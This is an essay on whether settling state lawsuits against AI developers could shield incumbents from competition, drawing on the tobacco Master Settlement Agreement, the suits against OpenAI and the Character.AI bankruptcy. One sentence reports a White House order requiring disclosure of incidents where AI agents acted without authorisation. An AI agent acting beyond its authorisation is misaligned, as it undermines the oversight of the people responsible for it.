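# Can governing AI by legal settlement entrench incumbent developers?

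## Legal settlements that act as regulation, from tobacco to AI

A regulatory settlement is a negotiated end to mass litigation that also sets continuing rules or charges for an industry. The standard American example is the Master Settlement Agreement (MSA) of November 1998, in which the four largest US cigarette makers agreed to pay 46 states every year indefinitely and to give up much of their advertising. The companies negotiated these terms with the attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers. Congress had earlier failed to pass a similar plan.

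AI developers may face such a deal. Since June 2026, at least eleven states have sued OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and some want courts to restrict how it tests new models. If these suits end as the tobacco suits did, a contract that OpenAI helped write could become an important piece of AI regulation in the United States. Anyone who drafts, approves or judges that contract needs to know how it would affect companies that took no part in the talks, especially whether it would shield the firms that signed it from new competitors.

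### How a mass lawsuit ends in a settlement

A state attorney general can sue a company in the state's name, usually under a consumer protection law or to recover public money, and dozens of attorneys general can sue the same company at once. Private plaintiffs can bring a class action, in which a few named people sue on behalf of everyone with the same complaint. Few cases of either kind reach a verdict. A trial might cost the company a ruinous sum or leave the plaintiffs with nothing after years of work, so both sides have reason to bargain. The resulting settlement is a contract in which the company pays, and often promises to change its behavior, and the plaintiffs drop the case.

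In return for its money, the company gets a release, which is the plaintiffs' promise not to sue it again over the settled claims. The parties negotiate how much the release covers. In the MSA, the states gave up past and future claims for the costs of smoking-related illness, according to *Tobacco*, a chapter in the attorneys general's own handbook (Hering, 2018). The states did not give up anyone else's claims, so smokers could still sue for themselves, alone or as a class, and seek punitive damages. A signatory is a firm that has signed the settlement, is bound by it and holds the release. An outside firm is a present or future competitor that has not signed.

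A settlement on its own is only a contract, and a company that breaks it can be sued for breach. For stronger enforcement, the parties can ask a judge to enter their agreed terms as a court order, called a consent judgment or consent decree. The judge does this without deciding who was right. The court can then enforce the terms directly, holding the company in contempt if necessary, and it may keep that power for years. A promise about product design or testing in a consent judgment works much like a regulation for the company that made it, but it does not bind other firms. Unless those firms choose to sign, the states need a statute or a new lawsuit to reach them.

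### The tobacco litigation, 1994 to 1998

Mississippi filed the first state suit against the cigarette makers in May 1994. Individual smokers had been suing for decades without success. Mississippi instead sought the money that Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, had spent on treating smokers. Minnesota sued that August and added claims of consumer fraud and of a conspiracy to keep safer cigarettes off the market. By the summer of 1997, as Hering recounts, forty states had sued.

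In *Tobacco Regulation through Litigation*, the economists Viscusi and Hersch (2010) doubt that the states had a winning case. The states still had to prove wrongful conduct, as smokers had failed to do, and their theory of harm was new. Viscusi's own estimates also suggested that smoking saved governments money on balance, because smokers die earlier and draw less in pensions and nursing care. Mississippi's lawyers attacked that argument before the companies had made it, calling any credit for such savings "utterly repugnant to a civilized society". No court settled the point, because none of the state cases ran to the end of a trial. The settlement amounts therefore reflect what both sides feared from a jury and are poor evidence of what the companies owed.

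In June 1997 the states and the major tobacco companies agreed on a national deal and asked Congress to make it law. The companies would pay an estimated $368 billion over 25 years. In return they would get immunity from class actions, freedom from punitive damages for past conduct and a $5 billion annual cap on what individual plaintiffs could collect. Congress raised the payments to $516 billion and removed the immunity. The companies then withdrew their support, and the bill failed.

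Four states whose cases were well advanced settled separately in 1997 and early 1998: Mississippi for $3.6 billion, Florida for $11.3 billion, Texas for $15.3 billion and Minnesota for $6.6 billion. Mississippi settled just before its trial and got more than it had asked for, which surprised the companies' own lawyers, according to Viscusi and Hersch.

The other 46 states, the District of Columbia and five territories signed the MSA, which took effect on November 23, 1998. It was worth about $206 billion to them over its first 25 years, and the payments continue after that. The payments rise and fall with cigarette sales, so they work like a tax. The manufacturers that signed also gave up cartoons, billboards and most sponsorship, dissolved their trade institutes and promised not to oppose certain laws meant to keep tobacco from minors. More than forty smaller manufacturers signed later.

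Alabama had never sued the tobacco companies. Its deputy attorney general had advised against it, arguing that the legal theories were weak and that a state wanting higher tobacco taxes should get them from its legislature. Alabama joined the MSA anyway, because once the other states had a deal, staying out meant leaving the money to them.

### Regulation through litigation

Viscusi and Hersch call this process regulation through litigation. Elected legislators must vote publicly to pass a statute, and an agency needs a statute to authorise any rule it makes. The agency normally publishes a draft, takes public comments and gives reasons that a court can review. The MSA's marketing rules had, in their words, "no legislative mandate granting authority to an agency to regulate", and were made without rulemaking or public participation. A small group of attorneys general played the pivotal part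 in secret negotiations. No state legislature ratified the settlement, and in Massachusetts the attorney general acted against the governor's views.

Their most relevant complaint concerns competitors. A company that started selling cigarettes after 1998 could not have deceived smokers decades earlier. It must still set money aside for each cigarette it sells, at the rate the original defendants pay, because the states passed laws requiring this as part of the settlement. Viscusi and Hersch find this unsurprising because the large manufacturers took part in the negotiations, and nobody there represented smokers or firms that did not yet exist.

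This criticism needs qualifying because the MSA by itself could not charge outside firms. Elected legislatures enacted the statutes that imposed the charge on newcomers. But those legislatures voted with their state's settlement money at stake, so they did not have an open choice about how to treat new competitors.

The states have a serious defence of the MSA. Congress had just failed to act, and the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) got clear power to regulate cigarettes only in 2009. The National Association of Attorneys General points out that the MSA's terms are in some ways broader than the FDA's authority even now, and that companies cannot raise constitutional defences against them. A cigarette maker that might challenge an advertising ban as a violation of free speech has a much harder time challenging a restriction it agreed to. The association also reports that US cigarette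 consumption fell by more than half between 1998 and 2019, and that regular smoking among high-school students fell from 36.4 percent in 1997 to 6.0 percent in 2019. Higher taxes and indoor smoking bans came in over the same years, so the MSA can explain only part of these declines. Still, critics of how the rules were made have to explain what else would have produced them in 1998.

Viscusi and Hersch propose a fair test, taken from their editor, Daniel Kessler: whether the settlement repaired an evident failure in the market, the courts or politics. For tobacco, the most plausible failure is political. They see no sign that the courts had failed, because the cases were settled before the courts could finish with them.

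### The state suits against OpenAI

The conditions that produced the tobacco deal are partly in place for AI. Congress has a broad AI bill before it but has not passed it, although OpenAI and its rival Anthropic support it. Meanwhile, lawsuits are accumulating. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, argue that the legal system may turn out to be the industry's most powerful regulator. They note that the law is starting to treat chatbots as products. Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what users post, probably does not cover what a company's own model writes. Liability for a dangerous product often depends on whether the maker could foresee the harm, and the heads of AI companies have publicly warned of harm for years. VandeHei and Allen also note that defence lawyers will say a company that warned early and worked on safeguards was being careful.

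Florida sued first, on June 1, 2026. According to *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026), the state calls ChatGPT a dangerous product and blames it for suicides among its users and for contributing to mass shootings. Florida wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable, and the penalties could run into billions of dollars.

On October 14 eight more states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Each filed in its own courts, but Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the states share the same outside counsel and that long passages of the complaints are identical. The states' main allegation is that OpenAI deceived parents and the public by telling them ChatGPT was safe when it gave dangerous medical advice, fed delusions and in some cases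 encouraged violence or suicide. They also allege that the company collected children's data without proper consent. Iowa adds a count over the testing of autonomous agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on computers by themselves.

Radar Digital's *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (2026) lists the states' demands, which include fines of up to $50,000 per violation, deletion of user data and restrictions on testing advanced models. The testing restrictions would affect how OpenAI develops its technology, whereas the tobacco settlement mostly governed how companies sold their products.

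Two of the largest states have also sued. Texas sued OpenAI and Altman under its consumer protection laws, as Law360 reported in *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. The California Attorney General filed a *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* on November 16, alleging that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it. Abatement is an order to remove a public nuisance, the legal term for conduct that harms the public at large, and an injunction is an order to do something or to stop doing it.

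OpenAI has responded to the state lawsuits by calling for rules that cover the whole industry. After the October suits, its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company wanted policies that "apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company" (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). After California's suit, he complained that the state had singled out OpenAI over a problem every major laboratory has found, and he offered to help develop "strong, practical safety standards for the entire industry" (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*).

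That reply may be sincere, but it still deserves suspicion. If the dangers are common to all chatbots, rules for one company protect only that company's customers and push users toward rivals that may be no safer. According to the states' own complaints, ChatGPT has nearly half of the American market, so a deal with OpenAI alone would leave out about half. But a large company that must accept costly duties also has a commercial interest in having smaller ones bound by them too. Either motive could lead to the same press statement, so only the terms of an actual proposal could help to distinguish them.

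As of December 5, 2026, no AI developer has reached a settlement with a large group of states. The closest precedent comes from social media, where Meta settled nearly every state's child-safety claims in August. The closest case in AI is the bankruptcy of Character.AI, a company whose chatbots imitate fictional characters and companions. On October 14, a coalition of 40 attorneys general filed a notice in the case. They were worried that a buyer could reverse the company's voluntary restrictions on minors' access, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). By the end of November, 42 attorneys general were trying to stop the sale, according to Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*. The company picked a winning bid of $24.7 million anyway, and The News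 International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) describes regulators still resisting ahead of a December court hearing. The case shows that states can act together against an AI firm, though they have yet to agree on terms with one.

### What would count as entrenchment

Entrenchment here means a lasting gain in the signatories' market position caused by the settlement rather than by better products. If OpenAI signed a settlement and kept its customers because the settlement made it too expensive for anyone else to offer them a chatbot, that would be entrenchment, whereas winning customers with a superior model would be competition.

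Entrenchment would usually come from a barrier to entry, which is a cost or rule that burdens new firms more than established ones. In a hypothetical case where every chatbot company must buy a safety audit for $20 million a year, a company with 100 million users would pay 20 cents per user, while a company with one million users would pay $20 per user, a hundred times as much.

A settlement can hurt its signatories and still entrench them. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a developer holds half the market and earns $10 billion a year, and that without a settlement new rivals would cut its share to 30 percent and its profit to $6 billion. It signs a deal that costs it $1 billion a year and keeps those rivals out. Its profit falls to $9 billion, so its executives can truthfully call the terms painful, but it earns $3 billion a year more than it would have without the deal. A large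 payment therefore doesn't prove that a deal is free of favours to the companies that sign it. It doesn't prove that the deal favours them either, because outside firms that escape the charge and can still reach customers may undercut the signatories and take their business.

Whether the tobacco levy protected the old companies depends on what it is compared with. Newcomers pay the same per pack as the old companies, so on the definition above the levy alone is not a barrier to entry. Viscusi and Hersch nonetheless call the arrangement a "competitive shield", because it took away the cost advantage that a firm with no past conduct to be sued over would otherwise have had. The levy plainly protected the old companies compared with a settlement that charged only the original defendants. It is much less clear that they were better off than they would have been with no settlement, when nobody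 would have paid the levy but they would still have faced the states in court.

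## Describing the market and the alternatives before a settlement

Anyone who says that a settlement entrenched its signatories is comparing the market after the deal with the market as it would have been without the deal, which economists call the counterfactual. Nobody can measure the counterfactual, but a good description of the market just before the deal, called a baseline, limits what anyone can plausibly claim about it. A baseline is best written before signing, when neither side yet knows which figures will help its case.

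### The cigarette market in 1997

The economists Bulow and Klemperer described the tobacco market and the alternatives at the time, in *The Tobacco Deal* (1998). They drew mostly on the companies' own accounts for 1997, the year of the failed national deal.

| Company | Share of cigarettes sold (percent) | Share squared | Operating profit per pack (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philip Morris | 49.2 | 2,421 | 41 |
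| RJR | 24.5 | 600 | 26 |
| Brown and Williamson | 16.2 | 262 | 21 |
| Lorillard | 8.7 | 76 | 37 |
| Liggett | 1.3 | 2 | 6 |

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the usual measure of concentration, is the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a hundred equal firms score 100. The cigarette market in 1997 scored about 3,360, roughly the same as a market split equally among three firms. Under the US merger guidelines of the time, any market above 1,800 counted as highly concentrated.

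The index detects new competition poorly, though. More than a hundred small manufacturers and importers shared perhaps 0.1 percent of the market when the companies made the 1997 deal, and an estimated 1.1 percent by 1998. If they took those sales from the five large firms in proportion to size, the index fell by only about 2 percent while the small firms' share grew elevenfold. A baseline for testing entrenchment therefore has to list the small firms separately.

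These small firms had little prospect of becoming large ones even without a settlement. Bulow and Klemperer point to smokers' loyalty to their brands, the ban on television and radio advertising since 1971, a shrinking market (Americans smoked 640 billion cigarettes in 1981 and 480 billion in 1997), and the fear of lawsuits. A large company thinking of entering the business had to expect to end up in court alongside the others. Manufacturing costs were not the obstacle, since Philip Morris, with half the market, made its cigarettes for only 5 cents a pack less than Lorillard, which had under a tenth of it.

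A settlement removes that last barrier, the threat of litigation, only for the signatories, because the release doesn't cover anyone else. Even a newcomer with no past conduct to answer for can be sued over what it sells now. A drafter should therefore record the threat of litigation as a barrier that existed before the deal, and then identify which developers the deal frees from it.

The baseline should also include prices, and its date matters. The wholesale price of a premium pack rose from 99.9 cents in March 1997 to 125.4 cents in August 1998, three months before the Master Settlement Agreement. Some of that increase offset the cost of the earlier settlements with individual states. An analyst who measures from August 1998 will miss it and underestimate how much settling raised prices.

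The large companies had already left room for cheaper competitors. By 1998 they charged around 70 cents or more for their deep-discount packs, while small firms sold theirs to wholesalers for about 34 cents. Bulow and Klemperer expected more such competition. They thought the industry would be vulnerable to new makers of generic cigarettes if litigation or legislation gave those makers a large cost advantage, a prediction tested in the years after 1998.

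A drafter also needs to know how hard the existing firms compete with each other. In 1992 Philip Morris and RJR tried to raise the price of discount cigarettes, but their smaller rivals would not follow. Philip Morris responded in April 1993 by cutting the price of Marlboro by 40 cents a pack. Federal Trade Commission staff judged in *Competition and the Financial Impact of the Proposed Tobacco Industry Settlement* (1997) that cigarette prices were above the competitive level but below what a perfect cartel would charge. A settlement could therefore harm smokers even if it kept out no new firms, by helping the five large firms stop undercutting each other.

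### Where the market begins and ends

All these figures are for cigarettes as a single market, but firms' shares varied by price segment. Philip Morris sold 58 percent of premium cigarettes but only 26 percent of discount ones, where RJR and Brown and Williamson both sold more. Deep-discount packs were about 4 percent of all sales in 1998. If the small firms made all their sales there, their 1 percent of the whole market was a fifth or a quarter of that segment. They were serious competitors for smokers looking for the cheapest pack.

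AI makes this problem worse, because there are more ways to define the market and no agreement on what to count. The widest consumer market is general-purpose chatbots in the United States. According to the states, ChatGPT has nearly half of it, close to Philip Morris's share of cigarettes in 1997. With that share, the concentration index could be anywhere from a little under 2,500 to around 5,000, which it would reach if a single rival held the rest. The figure for cigarettes was 3,360, so we can't tell from the leader's share alone whether chatbots are more or less concentrated than cigarettes were. But they are concentrated enough for a barrier to entry to matter.

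Character.AI was a significant firm in the narrower market for companion and role-play chatbots. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that the attorneys general put its monthly active users at more than 20 million. Its revenue from all sources was small, peaking at $5.3 million a month, or about 26 cents a month per user if it had a similar number of users at the time. Character.AI would therefore have a substantial market share if measured by users, but a negligible one beside the large developers if measured by revenue. Analysts of the cigarette market did not have this problem, because nearly all smokers paid for their cigarettes.

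Computing costs are the other figure to collect, because they show what it takes to stay in the business. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) gives the company's monthly spending on AI computing as $13.8 million in 2024, $10 million in 2025 and an average of about $7 million from January to August 2026. The company saved money partly by using cheaper hardware and partly by adapting open-weight models, which their developers publish for others to run and modify, instead of continuing to develop its own from scratch.

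That decision changes what "entry" means. A company that wants to sell a chatbot does not have to train a leading model if it can download a good one. A baseline should record how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones, with a date, because the lag changes. The shorter the lag, the easier it is for outside firms to compete with the signatories. Recording it also helps a drafter see where a settlement could do the most damage, since duties that discouraged developers from publishing their models would hurt every small company that builds on them, including many unknown to the negotiators.

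For a settlement over chatbot harms, the narrow market for companion chatbots is the more useful one to examine. Age checks and crisis safeguards may keep new companies out of that market while barely affecting competition among general chatbots, whose largest developers can afford them. A settlement that restricted the testing of advanced models would need to be assessed in the market for developing those models, where Character.AI no longer competed. Evaluators should choose the market based on which products the terms govern, not on which market shares look most reassuring.

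### If the lawsuits continue

A settlement rarely has a single counterfactual. The Federal Trade Commission's staff modeled several scenarios when they studied the 1997 tobacco deal. In one, cigarette prices rose by exactly the amount of the settlement payments. In others, the deal helped the companies coordinate, so prices rose further and the industry earned an extra $36 billion or $123 billion over 25 years. The staff called these scenarios illustrations rather than predictions, and anyone modeling an AI settlement should do the same.

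The method is still useful. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer has 49 percent of the market. Its lawyers estimate a one-in-four chance that the states win in court and the resulting orders cut its share to 35 percent. Otherwise, its share falls to 45 percent as rivals improve. Weighted by probability, these outcomes average 42.5 percent. A settlement that would leave the developer with 46 percent therefore puts it 3.5 percentage points ahead of what it could expect without one, even though its share would fall after signing.

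In that example, litigation opens the market because it threatens the leader. Litigation can also close the market to small firms, even without a verdict, because much of the cost of defending a lawsuit is no lower for a small firm. If a defence cost $50 million a year, again an invented figure, Philip Morris could have paid for a year of it with 1 percent of its 1997 operating profit, while Liggett would have needed two and a half years' profit.

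Character.AI looks like an example of this. Families had sued it over teenagers' deaths and self-harm, and several states were investigating it. On October 12, 2026, it filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, in which a court supervises a failing company while it reorganises or sells itself. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

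In its court papers, the company gives more weight to its costs. In one filing it attributed its shortage of cash to those costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reported that the company had more than $50 million in debt and told the court that high development costs had caused its bankruptcy. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, also reads the filings as showing that legal costs contributed but the business was unsustainable even without them.

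The company's finances support that reading. In the first eight months of 2026 it spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff, or about $9.5 million a month. Its highest monthly revenue would have fallen more than $4 million short of that, even without legal costs.

Litigation may have done harm that these figures do not isolate. Koebler argues that AI companies commonly face costs like Character.AI's, but that the survivors can raise new cash or, like Google and Meta, pay for AI with advertising revenue. Investors would have had good reason to hesitate over a company facing unknown liability from lawsuits. Employees were also leaving because they doubted the company would last. None of this proves that the lawsuits decided the outcome. At most, Character.AI's bankruptcy supports the claim that litigation can bankrupt a small firm that is already losing money, as many AI companies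 are.

The product did not disappear either. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (Character.AI Team, 2026) named a buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, that intends to keep the platform running. Its bid was worth more than $32 million. The $24.7 million reported by The News International was the cash part. Disney is to pay another $20 million for a licence to some of the company's technology and for certain legal claims. Investors had valued the whole company at $1 billion in 2023. A new owner that buys a chatbot at such a discount, possibly without most of the old liabilities, may be a stronger competitor than the company it replaces.

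Much depends on the sale hearing, scheduled for December 7 and 8. The states had been negotiating with Character.AI before the bankruptcy and "could not reach agreement". By mid-October only Kentucky had sued. The states then used the bankruptcy to ask for what they had not won by settlement. They want any buyer to verify ages by more than a stated birthday, restrict open-ended chats with minors, and remove characters that pose as doctors or therapists. They also want users to be able to delete their data before a sale.

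There are good reasons for these demands. A buyer might drop the company's voluntary limits on minors, and California objected that the plan offered no safeguards for people whose private chats were for sale (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns*, 2026). Character.AI replied that it was not selling to a data buyer and that no accounts of users under 18 would transfer. But a $32 million buyer might not be able to afford conditions that OpenAI could easily meet, and if the sale collapses, the companion market could lose one of its best-known products. That possible loss is a drawback of the states' position, even if protecting children is worth it.

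### If Congress acts

A statute would bind every firm in the market, and legislators can exempt small companies or phase in their duties as they grow. They can also put heavier burdens on small companies. The Federal Trade Commission's staff found that if Congress had enacted the national tobacco deal of 1997, firms that stayed out would have paid almost 50 percent more than if they had joined. Their money would have gone into escrow accounts to cover liability claims, and they would have gotten back what was left only after 35 years. Bulow and Klemperer concluded that the companies in the deal needed such provisions to keep newcomers from undermining their higher prices.

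Congress did at least hear from people outside the settlement talks. Antismoking groups, which had declined to join those talks, lobbied until the bill became unfavorable to the companies, and the companies then paid for television advertisements to defeat it. After that failure, a drafter should consider Congress unlikely to act in place of a settlement.

Similarly, OpenAI and Anthropic's support for the broad AI bill now before Congress does not prove that the bill would entrench them. To judge whether it would, we need to know how much of the cost of complying is fixed and whether small developers are exempt. The White House has proposed its own framework, which would override state AI laws and create no new regulator, according to a summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*. AGORA is an online collection of AI policy documents, and its editors had not yet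 reviewed this entry.

Overriding state law could help or hurt newcomers. It might help them by preventing states from copying the laws they used to collect money from cigarette makers outside the tobacco settlement. But if states could still sue under general consumer protection law, settlements would become one of their few remaining ways to shape AI. The companies large enough to be sued by dozens of states would then negotiate the rules.

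Some reformers would rather change who pays for harm than write detailed rules. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) describes growing interest in strict liability, under which a company answers for the harm it causes even if it was neither careless nor ill-intentioned. Kahn warns that this could curtail open-source AI, although it might spare small firms the expense of a compliance department. Someone who gives a model away earns nothing from its users and has little control over what they do with it, yet might owe damages for their conduct. A large developer can buy insurance or pay damages from its profits.

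### If companies regulate themselves

The remaining alternative is already in place. On September 29, 2026, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that, under the accord, companies that train and deploy the most advanced models should have internal controls to monitor what the models can do, an internal team to check those controls, an external auditor to assess them, and an independent board committee to oversee all of it. The accord creates no legal requirement, though Trump called it morally binding.

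"Voluntary" needs some qualification. An order that Trump signed in June provided for voluntary review of the most advanced models, which Fortune (2026) described as a collaboration with participating companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. But Kahn sees a strong implication in such arrangements that companies that refused would face restrictions on releasing their products. In October the White House went further and ordered the leading developers to disclose incidents in which their AI agents acted without authorisation.

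The accord binds nobody outside the six, so it puts no direct barrier in a newcomer's way, and in this respect it is the least restrictive alternative to a settlement. It also protects the public least, since a signatory that breaks its word has broken no law. The accord could harm competition later. The six agreed to meet regularly to set standards for AI safety, and the accord allows that its measures might one day become law. If they do, six of the richest companies in the industry will have written the standard that their future competitors must meet. Google, for example, already has independent directors who can form an oversight committee, while a start-up whose board consists of its founders and an investor would have to recruit some first.

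The accord also affects how a drafter should estimate the cost of a settlement. By Mascellino's account, OpenAI and the other signatories have already committed to using outside auditors. Suppose a settlement later requires OpenAI to have one, and the states extend the same duty to every chatbot company. OpenAI would have had an auditor anyway, so the term would cost it almost nothing and should not count as a concession. A company outside the accord would bear the full cost because of the settlement, so only that company would be worse off than without the deal, even though both would have the same duties.

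## Choosing how the signatories pay

The size of a settlement is a poor guide to its cost to the companies or its effect on competition. The failed national tobacco deal of 1997 combined $10 billion in lump-sum damages with a projected $358.5 billion in charges on future cigarettes. Bulow and Klemperer calculated that each part would have cost the companies about the same amount.

The explanation is marginal cost, which is what a firm spends to make and sell one more unit. A firm sets its price by weighing the revenue from an extra sale against that cost. A charge on each sale adds to marginal cost and so affects the price, but a debt that doesn't vary with sales does not.

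A drafter can choose among three basic forms of payment: a lump sum for past conduct, a per-unit charge on future sales, or a fixed yearly total that the signatories split by current market share.

### A lump sum for past conduct

Suppose a company sells 100 million units at $2 each. Each unit costs $1 to make, so the company earns $100 million. At $2.10 it would sell only 89 million units and earn about $98 million, so it keeps the price at $2. If it then has to pay a lump sum of $50 million, it will have $50 million left at $2 and about $48 million left at $2.10, so $2 is still the better price.

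The company's profit is pq − C(q) − L, where p is the price, q the quantity sold, C(q) the cost of producing that quantity and L the lump sum. L is the same at every price, so it cannot change which price is most profitable.

The shareholders therefore bear the cost. A newcomer neither gains nor loses, because the market price does not change and the newcomer owes nothing. This no longer holds if a signatory has to cut investment to pay, or if the sum is large enough to bankrupt it, since the remaining firms may then be able to charge more.

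Companies' limited funds also give states a reason to prefer other forms of payment. Viscusi and Hersch point out that the states could collect more in total through a charge on future sales than through a lump sum. Some antismoking advocates still wanted the lump sum because it would do the most immediate harm to the industry. Under the MSA, the companies paid only $2.4 billion in proportion to their market values, and nearly all the rest depends on cigarette sales.

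### A charge on every future sale

If the invented company pays a charge of 50 cents on each unit instead of a lump sum, a price of $2 leaves it 50 cents a unit on 100 million units, or $50 million. A price of $2.10 leaves it 60 cents a unit on 89 million units, or about $53 million, so raising the price is now worthwhile.

That example assumes rivals keep their prices unchanged. If they pay the same charge, they have the same reason to raise prices, so the company loses fewer customers and can pass on more of the charge. A charge on one company alone would be much harder to pass on, because its customers could switch to a rival that didn't pay it.

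How much of a common charge firms pass on to buyers depends on how demand responds to price. Bulow and Klemperer used a standard model of a market with few firms, in which each firm chooses how much to sell while taking its rivals' sales as given. With the demand curve economists commonly use for cigarettes, the price rises by the amount of the charge. With a straight-line demand curve, their formula implies that four equal firms would pass on 80 percent. Other curves give more than 100 percent, and a charge passed on at 110 percent would probably increase the firms' profits.

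For the 1997 national deal, Bulow and Klemperer assumed that the companies would pass on the charge in full and keep earning about 33 cents a pack. The charge would have reached 62 cents a pack after five years, raising the price of a pack from about $2 by 31 percent. Economists estimated that a 10 percent price rise cut cigarette sales by about 4 percent, so sales would have fallen by about 12 percent. The companies' profits of $8 billion a year would have fallen in proportion, by about $1 billion. The charge would have raised $15 billion a year at 1997 sales, and about $13 billion after the fall in sales.

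The companies could hand over $13 for every dollar of profit they lost because smokers would supply most of the money. Governments would have gained less than $13 billion, because falling sales would have reduced revenue from existing cigarette taxes and smokers would have spent less on other things. After allowing for both effects, Bulow and Klemperer put the net gain at about $8 billion.

The $1 billion estimate is sensitive to its main assumption. If the companies had passed on only 90 percent of the charge, the same arithmetic gives a loss of about $2.2 billion a year. The estimate also leaves out the lump sum and the lawsuits that the deal would have allowed to continue. In total, Bulow and Klemperer thought the deal might have cost the companies 40 percent of what their US cigarette businesses would have been worth without litigation. They still expected investors to welcome it, because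 the threat of litigation had already lowered the companies' share prices by more than that.

These estimates do not describe the MSA, which imposed a smaller charge and gave the companies less legal protection. Viscusi and Hersch calculate that the MSA's charge was 33 cents a pack at 2004 to 2007 payment levels. The four earlier state settlements added about 7 cents, for a total of about 40 cents.

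### A fixed total split by market share

A fixed total looks like a compromise between the other two forms because the industry owes the same sum every year, as with a lump sum, but each company's share depends on its sales. This gives the largest company a subtle advantage.

Suppose the industry owes $40 and sells 100 packs, an average of 40 cents a pack. The leader sells 49 of them and pays $19.60. If it sells one more and its rivals' sales stay the same, it has sold 50 of 101 packs and owes about $19.80, which is 20 cents more. If a newcomer sells the extra pack instead, it owes almost 40 cents for its 1 of 101 packs.

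The difference arises because an extra pack spreads the same total over more sales. Everyone's charge per pack falls slightly, and a company that sells half the packs gets half of the saving. To derive this in general, call the total T, the industry's sales Q and firm i's sales q_i, so that its market share s_i is q_i/Q. The firm pays T × q_i/Q. The extra payment for one more unit, with rivals' sales held constant, is the derivative of that amount with respect to q_i:

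T/Q − T × q_i/Q² = (T/Q)(1 − s_i)

T/Q is the average charge per unit. The table applies the formula to the cigarette companies' 1997 market shares, at an average charge of 40 cents a pack.

| Company | Market share (percent) | Charge on one extra pack (cents) |
|---|---|---|
| Philip Morris | 49.2 | 20.3 |
| RJR | 24.5 | 30.2 |
| Brown and Williamson | 16.2 | 33.5 |
| Lorillard | 8.7 | 36.5 |
| Liggett | 1.3 | 39.5 |
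| New entrant | close to 0 | close to 40 |

The leader gets the full advantage only if its extra sale is new to the industry. If it takes the sale from a rival, industry sales do not change, nobody's rate falls, and the leader pays the full 40 cents. For cases in between, Bulow and Klemperer multiply the firm's share, s_i, by δ, the number of sales the industry gains for each extra sale the firm makes. The marginal charge becomes (T/Q)(1 − δs_i). If half of Philip Morris's extra sales came from rivals, it would pay about 30 cents on each. A fixed total therefore rewards companies for recruiting new smokers over competing for existing ones, which conflicts with the purpose of an antismoking measure.

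Congress nearly adopted this form of payment in a 1998 Senate bill, which set total payments for its first few years. These would have reached an average of about $1.10 a pack. Prices depend on the charge for selling one more pack, so in a model with four equal firms they would have risen by only 82.5 cents. The firms would have had to pay the other 27.5 cents out of a profit of 33 cents a pack. A fixed total therefore reduces the signatories' profits far more than a per-unit charge with the same average. It also increases the leader's market share.

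It is also worse for a newcomer that has to pay it. In the same model, an average charge of 40 cents raises the price by 30 cents, so a newcomer would earn 10 cents less per pack than before the settlement. Under a per-unit charge that firms passed on in full, the newcomer would earn the same per pack as before.

The MSA works almost like a per-unit charge, although on paper it resembles a fixed total. One of its clauses, in the online contract library Law Insider, makes each original signatory pay its market share of a $300 million base amount for antismoking education, but adjusts the base amount for volume. Heidi Heitkamp, who negotiated for North Dakota as its attorney general, told the North Dakota Legislature in 1999 that if companies ship fewer cigarettes, payments fall by an equal amount. If the total always moves in proportion to sales, T equals a constant rate t multiplied by Q,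 and firm i pays t × q_i, so its market share drops out of the formula. Compared with a fixed total, this is better for the signatories' profits and less favorable to Philip Morris's market share.

The rate per pack rises over time, however. The payments never end, and the formula in the California Attorney General's *Tobacco Manufacturers* raises them each year by consumer price inflation or 3 percent, whichever is greater. At 3 percent a year, a charge of 40 cents would reach about 84 cents after 25 years.

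### The resemblance to a price agreement

If the four large cigarette companies had privately agreed to add 40 cents to every pack, they would have broken antitrust law. Bulow, then director of economics at the Federal Trade Commission but speaking for himself, argued in a speech to antitrust lawyers that the tobacco settlements did much the same thing. He compared the settlements to four competitors putting their debts into a joint trust and financing it with a fee on every unit they sold. The companies used most of the extra revenue to settle their lawsuits, which was worth a great deal to them.

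Bulow also invented an example of what more sophisticated lawyers might do. An environmental group sues a few large coal companies over global warming. The companies settle by agreeing to pay $1 on every future ton they sell, but each gets an exemption equal to 80 percent of its sales in a base year. Each additional ton then costs a company $1 more, so the price rises by about $1. The average cost per ton rises by less than 20 cents because most sales are exempt, so the companies' profits rise sharply at their customers' expense.

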